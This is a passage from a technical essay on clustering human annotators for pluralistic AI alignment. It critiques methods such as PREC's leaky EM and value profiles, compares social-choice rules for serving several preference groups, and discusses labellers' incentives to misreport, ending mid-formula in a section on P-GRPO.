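The leak, ν, was 0.05 in the experiments. It matters most for small clusters. With 30 people and 50 labels each, a cluster of 15 has 750 labels of its own, and the leak adds the equivalent of 37.5 from everyone else. A cluster of three has 150, and the leak adds 67.5, or nearly a third of the total. The leak therefore makes a small cluster's reward model less likely to overfit, but also moves it towards the population average. An empty cluster's model still trains on everyone's labels, whereas in hard EM it would stay unchanged.

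Leaky EM has the same problem with borderline cases as hard EM, so the paper's description of the leak as interpolating between hard and soft assignment is misleading. Soft EM weights people by how certain their assignment is, but leaky EM gives someone with a 51% probability of belonging to a cluster the same weights as someone with a 99% probability. Increasing ν towards 1 moves the method towards pooling, where every person counts equally for every cluster.

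The researchers prove that leaky EM never makes its objective worse. For K clusters, let c = 1 + ν(K − 1), and let qᵢₖ be 1/c for person i's assigned cluster and ν/c for each of the others. With three clusters and a leak of 0.05, these are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The objective is

F = Σᵢ [ Σₖ qᵢₖ log(ρₖLᵢₖ) + H(qᵢ) ]

where ρₖ is cluster k's share of the population, Lᵢₖ is the probability of all of person i's labels under its reward model, and H is entropy again. This is the right-hand side of the inequality behind ordinary EM with a restricted choice of weights, so F can never exceed the log-likelihood.

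Assigning each person to their most probable cluster gives the highest possible F for fixed reward models. The leaky M-step then raises F or leaves it unchanged while the assignments stay fixed. Because the log-likelihood of a set of labels can't be above zero, F has an upper limit and its values must converge.

This guarantee applies only if the cluster shares stay fixed and each update of the reward models improves the weighted fit. It doesn't ensure that F converges to a good solution. F is only a lower bound on the likelihood, so the likelihood could fall while F rises. F also gives a small weight to how well each person's labels fit the clusters they don't belong to, so it slightly favours clusters that resemble each other.

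### Thirty simulated users

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots that are standard in robotics research, called HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They defined three qualities for each robot, each scored from 0 to 1. For HalfCheetah and Ant, these were a stable posture, a consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, they were energy efficiency, a stable posture and a regular gait.

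Each simulated user was a set of three weights that summed to one. A user labelled a clip "good" if the weighted sum of its three quality scores was above 0.5. If a clip scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, a user with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give it 0.74 and call it good, while a user with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would give it 0.38 and call it bad.

Each of the 30 users had 50 labels. The researchers calculated silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz scores from the users' true weights and averaged the scores over the four bodies.

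| Method | Silhouette, K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | Calinski–Harabasz, K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| K-means on good and bad clips | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 289 | 213 | 144 |
| Separate neural network per user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 159 | 121 | 81 |
| K-means, true qualities known | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 403 | 299 | 175 |
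| Weights fitted per user, true qualities known, then k-means | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 379 | 304 | 187 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 406 | 411 | 383 |

PREC had the best average in every column, even against two methods that were given the three qualities on which users based their labels. The researchers say this is because the other methods first estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels and then group the estimates, so errors in the estimates cause errors in the groups. PREC pools labels while it is still forming the groups. They call this joint approach novel, although MaxMin-RLHF had already done much the same for language models in 2024.

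With two clusters, PREC's advantage is small and inconsistent. On Walker2d, its silhouette was 0.625, and all three versions of k-means scored slightly higher, up to 0.643. On Hopper, PREC had the best silhouette but a lower Calinski–Harabasz score than both methods that were given the true qualities (400 against about 440). Random grouping has identical scores on all four bodies, so the researchers evidently reused the same simulated users instead of drawing four independent samples.

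### Compact clusters without groups

The large advantage with five clusters needs more explanation, because the published scores don't distinguish between the kinds of population the researchers created. In some populations, the users' weights formed two or three groups. In others, the weights were spread near the edges of the triangle of possible weights or scattered at random.

If a population has two tight groups, dividing it into five clusters must split at least one of them, and the silhouette falls because people now have close neighbours in other clusters. K-means normally uses all five clusters, but PREC can leave clusters empty, which would keep its silhouette high. That would be sensible with only two groups, but it would make PREC better at ignoring an excessive K, not at finding five groups. The score tables don't include how many clusters PREC actually used.

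Like the separation index in the Swiss study, the silhouette can be high for a population without groups. If 30 people's weights on one value are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, dividing them into two, three or five equal intervals gives silhouettes of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.49, close to PREC's 0.64, 0.61 and 0.54. The comparison is rough because PREC's users had three weights, which can vary in two directions. The evenly spaced people's Calinski–Harabasz scores would be 84, 109 and 154, much lower than PREC's, but this score has no upper limit, so a few populations with tight groups can dominate its average.

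Clusters can also follow a population's real structure and still score low. According to scikit-learn's documentation, both measures tend to be higher for convex clusters, which have no hollows or bends. A cluster that bends around a corner of the triangle would score low, even if each person in it were close to another member.

For the populations with two or three planted groups, the researchers could have reported the ARI, which would have shown whether PREC put people in the right group. Compactness can't show that. A separate result for the scattered populations would have been just as useful, because the best a clustering can do there is divide a continuum reasonably, not discover groups.

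### Did people get better policies?

The researchers also measured how well the finished policies served the users by letting each cluster's policy control the simulated body and scoring its movements by each member's true weights. Utilitarian welfare is the average score over all users, egalitarian welfare is the average for the worst-off 30%, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which falls when scores are unequal.

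The researchers compared PREC with a pooled model, separate models for each user and three published methods for learning from many people. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five clusters did best on all three measures for all four bodies. Two of the published methods were designed for language models and one for learning during live interaction, so the researchers had to adapt them considerably. This makes those comparisons less informative than the ones with the pooled and separate models.

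To find out which parts of PREC mattered, the researchers removed the pretrained encoder, the leak or both. The table gives the average score, then the average for the worst-off 30%, both averaged over versions with two, three and five clusters.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.798 / 0.574 | 0.468 / 0.165 | 0.766 / 0.585 | 0.577 / 0.481 |
| Hard EM instead of leaky EM | 0.790 / 0.565 | 0.436 / 0.146 | 0.747 / 0.553 | 0.551 / 0.364 |
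| No pretrained encoder | 0.784 / 0.545 | 0.417 / 0.141 | 0.643 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.425 |
| Neither | 0.786 / 0.555 | 0.413 / 0.132 | 0.680 / 0.564 | 0.482 / 0.188 |

The encoder made more difference to the average than the leak did. Leaky EM raised the average by only 0.008 to 0.032, but on Walker2d it raised the score of the worst-off from 0.364 to 0.481. This fits its purpose, because people in small clusters have the most to lose from an overfitted reward model. The leak isn't always helpful, however. Without the pretrained encoder, it lowered both scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which contradicts the paper's statement that removing both parts gives the weakest version. (The paper also gives the version with neither part a Nash welfare of 0.421 on Ant, above its average of 0.413. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

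The users called a clip good only if it scored above 0.5. By that standard, the average Ant user would have been dissatisfied with the policy they got, and the worst-off very dissatisfied. We can't tell how much of this is due to the clustering. A low score could come from a bad assignment, a bad reward model, a policy that failed to learn, or a user wanting movements that the recordings don't contain. Policies trained on the true groups, or on the users' true weights, would have helped to separate these causes.

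The advantage of clustering also depended on the number of labels. On Hopper, PREC did much better than pooled and separate models when each user supplied 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels, separate models had the highest average and Nash welfare. The researchers reasonably reply that a company may still be unable to validate a policy for every user. The worst-off users fared relatively well under the pooled model when labels were scarce, but much worse as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500. The researchers think this happened because preferences became more diverse and conflicting. But the same 30 people disagree just as much whether they supply 50 labels or 500, so a likelier reason is that more data let the pooled model follow the majority more closely.

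### Simulated mistakes

The researchers repeated the welfare tests with errors in the labels. They adapted five kinds from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose creators argued that testing only with perfectly rational simulated teachers is unrealistic:

- Stochastic users label clips partly at random.
- Myopic users pay more attention to the end of a clip.
- Some labels are simply the wrong way round.
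- Some labels are missing.
- Clips close to the borderline get a label halfway between good and bad.

Each label was subject to one of the five, chosen at random. This altered 16% of labels at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher. PREC's advantage largely persisted at both levels.

The noise was fairly severe. Under the stochastic rule at the lower level, the probability of a "good" label is 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.5)), where s is the user's score for the clip. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this probability is between 38% and 62%, even for a clip the user loves or hates.

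PREC's experiments used the easiest kind of noise for a clustering algorithm to handle. Every user had the same mixture of errors, and the random errors were independent from label to label, so they tend to cancel out when the algorithm pools people's labels. In real data, some people are probably more careless than others, and the careless ones can end up in a false cluster of their own. PREC's experiments don't test this case.

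### From scripted users to real ones

The scripted users also make the task easier because their preferences have the form that the analysis assumes. Each user has fixed weights on three qualities, and all users understand those qualities in the same way. PREC's reward models are neural networks and don't require preferences to be weighted sums, but the clustering scores do, because they measure distances between weights. A person who rejects any unstable movement, however efficient, may have no set of weights from which to calculate a distance.

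The simulated users also all had the same threshold of 0.5, whereas real people differ in how easily they are pleased. Two users with identical weights but thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would disagree about every clip that scored between the two. PREC has no setting for an individual's leniency, so it might group people by how strict they are instead of by what they value. Comparisons between two clips avoid this problem, because a strict person and a lenient one can still prefer the same clip.

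Experiments with real people give more reason for caution. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that some learning methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones on easy movement tasks, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues had fifty people judge which clip in each pair better showed a simulated walker standing, walking or running. In the first round, the majority's answer matched a scripted teacher's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. People often declared ties, which the scripted teacher never did.

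Policies trained on human labels and those trained on scripted labels performed about equally well until the last round of feedback. After that, the policies trained on human labels reached 61% of the ideal performance for standing, compared with 96% for those trained on scripted labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are useful for developing methods, but that results from them may not carry over to people.

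The participants in their study all had the same description of the task, so they weren't expressing different values. Yet in the first round they agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and even in the last round it was 0.45. Much of the disagreement among real annotators may therefore come from clips that are hard to judge rather than from different values. Scripted users with different weights produce none of this disagreement unless the researchers add it, and the PREC paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

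## Do groups found among real people mean anything outside the data?

When annotators are simulated, a developer can use an adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the annotators' true groups. This isn't possible with real people, because nobody knows whether they have true groups. Developers can use four other checks instead, but none of them can show by itself that the groups exist.

The most useful substitute is prediction of held-out answers, the same test that can help choose K. If the cluster models predict these answers better than a pooled model, knowing a person's cluster helps predict their answers to questions the algorithm hasn't seen. That makes the clusters useful, but it doesn't show that they are distinct groups, because dividing a continuum into intervals also improves predictions.

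Another test is whether the clusters are stable. Rerunning the algorithm on the same people with a new random seed, as in the Swiss study, tests only whether the result depends on the algorithm's random starting point. It is better to split the people into random halves, learn clusters from each half, sort everybody by both sets of clusters and score how well the two sortings agree. A low score means that the clusters depend on who happened to take part, but a high score can occur even when there are no groups. Suppose 1,000 people's weights on thrift are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that there are no groups, and the algorithm divides each half of the sample into two clusters. Both dividing lines will fall close to 0.5, and about 98% of people will land on the same side both times.

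Clusters may also correlate with facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as trip purposes in the Swiss survey. This makes it unlikely that they are pure noise. But a continuous trait can correlate with such facts too, so a correlation doesn't show that people fall into distinct groups. A missing correlation may only mean that researchers recorded the wrong facts.

Finally, the developer can ask members whether a description of their cluster fits them. People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, so a good test is to show each person two descriptions, one of their own cluster and one of another, without saying which is which. If members pick their own about half the time, they do no better than chance, and the description doesn't distinguish their cluster from the other. This test only works for clusters that can be described in words.

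### Describing a person in words

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, build clusters from written descriptions. They give a language model, the encoder, some of a person's past judgements and ask it for a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may hold. The prompt allows speculation as long as the list is exhaustive, and asks for general beliefs rather than ones tied to a particular question. A typical entry is "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior".

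Another language model, the decoder, reads this value profile and a new question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained the decoder but only prompted the encoder, which keeps the profiles in ordinary language.

They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, over five random splits. For each rater, they gave the encoder a random number of judgements and used the rest as prediction targets.

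The measure of a profile's usefulness is how much it lowers the decoder's average penalty, the same logarithmic penalty used to train reward models. On OpinionQA, a set of US opinion survey questions, a pooled decoder that has no information about the person has a penalty of 0.987. Giving the decoder up to 32 of the person's past answers lowers the penalty to 0.829, and giving it a profile written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instead lowers the penalty to 0.870. The past answers therefore lower the penalty by 0.158 and the profile lowers it by 0.117, or 74% as much.

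Across the four larger datasets, profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the information in past answers. The first author's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), repeats this result as "over 70%". But past answers contained little information about a person's next answer. On OpinionQA, even 32 past answers removed only 16% of the decoder's penalty, and the profile removed 12%, so most of what determines the next answer remained unexplained.

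How useful the profiles are for prediction also depends on which model writes them. On DICES, a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations are toxic, predictions were worse with profiles written by two smaller models than with no profile.

### Sorting people into a fixed number of clusters

Each cluster in this method has one written profile, and the developer chooses the number of clusters, K. The algorithm works as follows:

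1. Pick 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. Have the decoder predict the answers to every question under every candidate profile, and store the probabilities in a table.
3. For each person and candidate, add up the penalties on the person's known answers.
4. Start with K candidates. Taking one at a time, replace it with whichever candidate gives the lowest total penalty when each person uses the best of the K. Stop when no replacement helps.
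5. Place each new person in the cluster whose profile best predicts their known answers.

This resembles hard EM, except that the algorithm picks each cluster's model from a list instead of refitting it. It compares each person with profiles, not with other people, so people don't need to have judged the same questions. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four profiles from 100, so the search changes one profile at a time and may miss the best set. Once the clusters are fixed, the researchers train a new decoder whose only information about each person is their cluster.

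The next table gives accuracy on held-back answers from new raters. The last column gives the share of the information provided by past answers that two, four and eight clusters keep.

| Dataset | Raters | Pooled | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | Own profile | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 10,000 | 52.0% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 56%, 69%, 77% |
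| DICES (toxicity) | 160 | 71.8% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 60%, 88%, 93% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar (hate speech) | 864 | 70.5% | 70.1% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 74.8% | −5%, 37%, 46% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 4,500 | 59.2% | 59.4% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 77.3% | 0%, 20%, 23% |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 259 | 24.8% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.8% | −4%, −19%, −14% |
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 1,400 | 56.6% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 131%, 114%, 5% |

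(The paper's text gives 51% for two OpinionQA clusters, but its detailed results give 56%.)

The gains on OpinionQA and DICES are the best evidence so far that clusters of real people can predict new answers. On hate speech, using two clusters didn't help, but using four improved results by about two points. ValuePrism provides no evidence about real people, because its "raters" are values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as annotators.

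On Habermas, clustering didn't help. The PRISM result is too noisy to interpret. Two clusters gained 3.6 points and eight gained nothing, but the pooled figure alone has a margin of error of two points. The percentages go above 100 because past answers barely helped either, which isn't surprising since people supplied fewer than six comparisons each.

Some of the clusters' apparent 93% efficiency on DICES comes from having more data than the decoder that provides the 100% mark. DICES raters made about 400 judgements each, and the clustering could use all of those set aside for it, around 200 per rater on average, while the decoder saw at most 16.

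### Modes of disagreement, or a scale of strictness?

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters on DICES and OpinionQA may fall into one of very few "modes" of agreement. They add that when clustering works less well, it is hard to tell whether the method missed the right groups or the variation is too complex for a few groups to capture.

Even where clustering works well, the clusters may not reflect separate groups. Suppose DICES raters differ only in how readily they call a conversation toxic, and that this strictness follows a bell curve, with no groups. The best division into two clusters would capture 64% of the variance between people, four clusters would capture 88%, and eight would capture 97%. The actual DICES clusters kept 60%, 88% and 93% of the information, which is roughly proportional to variance when differences between people are small. The match is probably partly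 luck, given the uneven comparison with 16 past answers, but it shows that a large gain from the first few clusters is not evidence of separate groups.

The cluster descriptions fit this reading. One of the two DICES clusters has a "narrow definition of toxicity" and the other a "strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". The researchers interpret this division as a difference in overall sensitivity to toxicity. Strictness may reflect a person's values, or just how they use a rating scale. On OpinionQA, the information kept rises more slowly as clusters are added, so opinions probably vary along more than one dimension.

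### Clusters against demographic groups

Companies that want a few models for a diverse public could use demographic groups instead of clusters. Sorensen and colleagues trained decoders that were given a person's answer to one demographic question, and compared them with decoders that were given the person's cluster. The figures below are reductions in the average penalty.

| Dataset | Best single demographic question | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | All demographics together |
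|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.091 (political ideology) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.128 |
| DICES | 0.002 (country) | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.010 (importance of religion) | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.003 |

The dissertation describes the clusters as "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size", which is true for DICES and for four clusters on hate speech, but not for OpinionQA. There, four clusters beat ideology by only about a fifth, two did slightly worse than ideology, and all the demographic questions together beat even eight clusters (0.121).

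The two methods also use different information, which complicates the comparison. The algorithm assigns a person to a cluster using their earlier answers to similar questions, whereas a demographic group uses a single fact. On OpinionQA, one past answer gave a gain of 0.023 and four gave 0.081, so a developer would learn more from asking about ideology than from looking at four past answers. Only demographic grouping works for a new user with no past answers.

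In OpinionQA, too, "demographics" covers both identity and values. The columns that the researchers classed as identity contributed 0.015 together, while those they classed as values contributed 0.106. The demographics that predict opinions well are mostly people's own statements of their values.

The OpinionQA clusters correspond to political ideology, which the algorithm had no access to. One consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. This is expected in a political survey, but noise wouldn't produce it. Every recorded demographic group is spread almost evenly across the four DICES clusters, so the only evidence for those clusters is how well they predict.

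### Would members recognise themselves?

Nobody has asked them. Sorensen and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well represented people feel by their profiles.

They did test whether a profile changes the decoder's predictions in a way that makes sense. They took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and had Gemini match each profile to its predictions. Gemini was right 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% of the time on the other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. So the words in a profile affect the predictions much as a reader would expect. The person it describes could still reject the profile, because several sets of values can explain the same judgements and the encoder may pick the wrong one.

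Some descriptions would make a recognition test difficult. Both DICES profiles put intention before impact, so that entry can't help anyone choose between them. "Possible political bias" could apply to almost anyone. For other datasets, the paper's appendix repeats the DICES descriptions, evidently by mistake, so a reader looking up the OpinionQA clusters finds definitions of toxicity where the main text mentions economic conservatism.

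### Other real annotators

The evidence is weaker in the Reddit study by Shashidhar and colleagues. Two clusters of workers gained about a point over a pooled model, but the study reports no error bars. The researchers also learned 16-number embeddings for all 40 workers and point to four pairs with similarities beyond ±0.6. Forty random lists of 16 numbers would contain eight or nine such pairs.

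A stronger pooled model may improve predictions as much as clustering does. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model trained on 21,474 PRISM comparisons correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by people left out of training, about three percentage points more than a much smaller language model trained on the same data. The clustering study used different PRISM comparisons, so its 60.2% isn't directly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a gain from clustering should show that it holds against a stronger pooled model.

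*PrefMoE* (2026) reports that a reward model works better with several components, called experts. With movement labels from 100 crowd workers, using two experts instead of one raised the trained policies' average score by 4.2 points, and using four added another 2.7. These gains show that having several experts helps a reward model handle labels from many people, but they don't show that the people form four groups, because an expert isn't a set of annotators and adding experts also makes a model more flexible.

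### The objection that people don't form stable groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object to clustering itself. They argue that it assumes each group has stable, coherent preferences across contexts, while real preferences are fluid and depend heavily on context. They add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very fine groups may have too little data to train a reward model. They propose instead a small set of reward functions, chosen so that in each comparison the share scoring a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it, without assigning anyone to a group.

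This argument comes from earlier research rather than their own experiments, and it combines several problems. One is that people may contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator rated the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt on two occasions and gave scores at least 15 points apart, and in some cases up to 90. No cluster can predict both scores. But the researchers searched specifically for inconsistent scores, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

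Dependence on context does not by itself harm clustering. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can represent a group that wants brief answers about train times and long ones about bereavement. Halpern and colleagues also model each annotator's preferences as fixed once the context is known. Clustering fails when the groups change with the subject. Ana and Ben might want the same kind of medical advice and opposite kinds of political commentary. If people divided in two on each of five subjects, independently, representing them all would take 32 clusters. Shen and colleagues designed a mixture of reward models that weights each model according to the prompt, which helps with changing subjects but does not track individuals.

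There will always be some disagreement within a group. Predictions based on eight OpinionQA clusters were still wrong for 39% of answers. How much this matters depends on what the clusters are for.

### A useful summary without a natural kind

One reply is that a cluster can be useful, as a clothing size is, without being a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that exists regardless of anyone's purposes, such as a chemical element. Sorensen and colleagues' reasons for clustering are practical. They want to find common patterns of disagreement, avoid excessive personalisation and reduce the privacy risk of inferring each person's values.

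I think this reply succeeds, to use the voice of a sympathetic reviewer, but it is expensive.

A developer who relies on clustering can't treat a cluster as a community with shared interests, and has to check that the clusters are still useful whenever the questions or the users change. Some people may fit no cluster. The method can identify them because their penalty is high even under the profile that fits them best. They may have unusual values or be answering at random.

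Several observations would help decide between these views:

| Test | Separate, stable groups | A continuum | Preferences that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people the same questions again | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers, except on close calls | Many different answers |
| Look for people midway between clusters | Few | Many | The same person moves around |
| Collect more people and answers | The best K settles | The best K keeps rising | No K gives a lasting gain |
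| Cluster again using other subjects | The same people end up together | People keep a similar order along the scale | The groups change |

The last test addresses Halpern and colleagues' objection most directly. A developer would cluster people by their answers on half of the topics, cluster them again by the other half, and compare the results. Repeating this with a random division of the questions would show how much agreement to expect given the amount of data. The value-profile experiments divided each rater's judgements at random within one dataset, so they can't show whether people who agree about toxicity also agree about anything else.

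Evidence for separate groups would resemble a finding in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Community Notes lets users of the social network X add notes to posts and rate one another's notes. The researchers described each rater by 200 numbers learned from past ratings, then measured how similar the raters were in each pair who had rated the same note. The similarities had two peaks, one for pairs who tended to agree and one for pairs who tended to disagree, a pattern that two opposed camps would produce.

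A continuum could also produce two peaks in the similarity between pairs of raters. If similarity depends on the angle between two raters' lists of numbers, and one political dimension dominates, the lists of everybody left of centre point one way and the rest point the other. The pairs then form two peaks even if the raters are spread evenly along that dimension. Raters also choose which notes to rate, and may prefer the divisive ones. Plotting individual raters along the dimension, instead of pairs, would show whether the middle is empty.

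## What should a system do with the groups once it has them?

Developers can give each cluster its own policy, such as a chatbot trained on that cluster's reward model. Or they can train one policy for everybody and use the clusters to decide whose wishes it follows when people disagree.

A separate policy for each group suits products that people use alone, such as a writing assistant, but doesn't work for decisions that affect everyone at once. A forum can't apply five moderation policies to the same post, and a transplant service can't use two rules to allocate the same kidney.

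Halpern and colleagues describe some arrangements in between. A chatbot with several policies can show the user an answer from each, merge the answers into one statement, or pick a policy at random for each request, with probability proportional to the policy's weight. Random picking gives every view its share over many requests, but a user from a 40% minority still gets the majority's policy 60% of the time.

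### Three rules for choosing one policy

Suppose a benefits office wants one chatbot. One cluster, 60% of its users, likes brief answers, and the other 40% like full ones. If uₖ is the score that cluster k's reward model gives a policy and ηₖ is the cluster's share of the population, three common rules are to maximise

- utilitarian welfare: Σₖ ηₖuₖ, the average score
- max-min welfare: minₖ uₖ, the score of the worst-off cluster
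- Nash welfare: Πₖ uₖ^ηₖ, a geometric mean weighted by cluster size

| Policy | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Utilitarian | Max-min | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 10 | 2 | **6.8** | 2 | 5.3 |
| Brief answers with key details | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | **6.1** |
| Medium-length answers | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5** | 5.0 |

Each rule picks a different policy. The utilitarian rule allows a low score for the minority because the majority gains more in total. Compared with brief answers, the max-min choice raises the minority's score by three points and lowers the majority's by five. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes, so it weighs heavily against very low scores while still counting everyone else's.

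The choice also depends on how the developer has scaled the scores. If every score for the 40% doubles, the utilitarian and max-min rules both switch to brief answers with key details, and the Nash rule's choice doesn't change. If every score for the 40% rises by ten instead, the utilitarian rule's choice doesn't change, but the other two rules switch to brief answers. Each cluster's reward model has an arbitrary zero, so a developer has to choose a zero for each cluster before using max-min or Nash welfare. One reasonable choice is the cluster's average score for the original language model, so that the rules compare improvements over that model.

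Voting avoids comparing scores, because each cluster only ranks the options. But voting rules also disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, whom we can treat as five clusters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
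| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The head-to-head contests form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins. Arrow's theorem shows that finding a better rule can't fully solve the problem. With at least three options, a rule must be a dictatorship if it turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimity and ranks each pair using only people's preferences about that pair.

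*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* tests how much the voting rule matters when each juror is a simulated person's reward model. The jurors rank candidate answers, and the system gives the winner. The simulated people came from three invented populations meant to resemble the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all 30 jurors came from one century, four voting rules chose the same winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, all four rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality, instant runoff and simple plurality most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head wins) chose the 20th-century jury's. So the rule matters most when jurors' values differ, which is also when developers are likely to want clusters.

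### Training for the worst-off cluster

Chakraborty and colleagues brought the max-min rule into RLHF in 2024, as their answer to the lower bound on the harm that pooling does to a subgroup. After learning a reward model for each cluster, their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Calculate each cluster's average reward under the current chatbot.
2. Update the chatbot to raise the reward of the cluster with the lowest average, with the usual penalty for straying from the original language model.

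When a different cluster has the lowest average reward, training switches to that cluster. The algorithm as printed compares the average rewards directly, so its result depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary.

In the larger of their two experiments, the researchers trained Tulu2-7B, a mid-sized language model for its time, for the three pairs of simulated groups described earlier (pupils and PhD students, for example). GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

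| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max-min training worked about equally well for both groups, while the pooled chatbots got worse for the second group as its share shrank. But the researchers appear to have trained the max-min version on an even split of annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled chatbot that had equal groups. Max-min training beat that chatbot by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With about 150 judgements behind each average, the standard error is around four points, so these gains could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't test max-min training on unequal groups, where it should help most. The smaller GPT-2 experiment did have an 80/20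 split, and max-min training produced reviews that satisfied both groups.

Max-min also gives a cluster of three people as much protection as a cluster of three thousand. This is useful if the three have a real and unusual need. But if they are careless annotators whom the algorithm has grouped together, their reward model is mostly noise, and training could mostly optimize a meaningless score.

### Minorities without a cluster

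These rules protect only the clusters the learner finds, so a minority benefits from max-min only if it has its own cluster. It may not get one if K is too small, if EM is poorly initialized, or if splitting a larger group improves the fit more.

For example, a population might have three groups, making up 50%, 40% and 10% of people, and the learner might put the two smaller groups in one cluster. Under the current chatbot, the 50% group scores 6, the 40% group 8 and the 10% group 1. The mixed cluster averages 6.6, so the max-min rule treats the 50% group as the worst off and trains for it next. The rule misses the 10% group because its low score is averaged with the 40% group's high score.

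Splitting a minority between clusters has a similar effect. If a fifth of the population wants candid answers and the algorithm spreads them evenly over two clusters, they're a fifth of each, and each reward model mostly follows the other four-fifths. Separate policies don't help them either, because each policy comes from a reward model they barely influenced.

The utilitarian rule is less sensitive to this mistake. If every cluster's score is the true average of its members' scores, regrouping people leaves the overall average unchanged, though it can change both max-min and Nash welfare. A developer who cares about the worst off should also look at individuals, for example by checking how well each person's cluster predicts their choices.

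### Reasons to misreport preferences

When one policy serves everybody, people can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Park and colleagues give the example of online ratings, where users may choose extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own view.

Suppose a system averages three people's reports of how often it should give answer A. One person wants 60% and the other two want 30%, so honest reports average 40%. If the first person claims to want 100%, the average rises to 53%, which is closer to the 60% they want. If all three misreport in this way, the developer can no longer learn much from the average about what they want.

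Separate policies weaken this incentive, because someone who lies about their preferences may end up with a policy designed for other people. People can still exaggerate to influence their own cluster's policy. Under max-min, training optimizes for the cluster with the lowest score, so a whole cluster might gain by appearing dissatisfied with everything.

Park and colleagues propose a remedy based on auction theory. Labellers state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and giving feedback carries a cost. The researchers assume that labellers benefit more when the combined probabilities are closer to their own, and they subtract any cost from that benefit. They set the costs so that each labeller does best by answering honestly and the combined result maximises total welfare. Auction designers often achieve this by charging people for the effect of their bids on everyone else.

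A company could apply such charges to paid annotators by adjusting their pay, but it could hardly charge users for clicking a thumbs-up button. The guarantee also assumes that people's motives take a particular form. It covers only a labeller acting alone, but members of a cluster have a shared interest in exaggerating together.

### Normalising rewards within clusters

A single model can also respond differently to each cluster if it is given a description of the user along with the prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters only while training such a model. Its method, P-GRPO, changes one step of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

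GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores them. It then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

GRPO advantage = (R − μ_G) / σ_G

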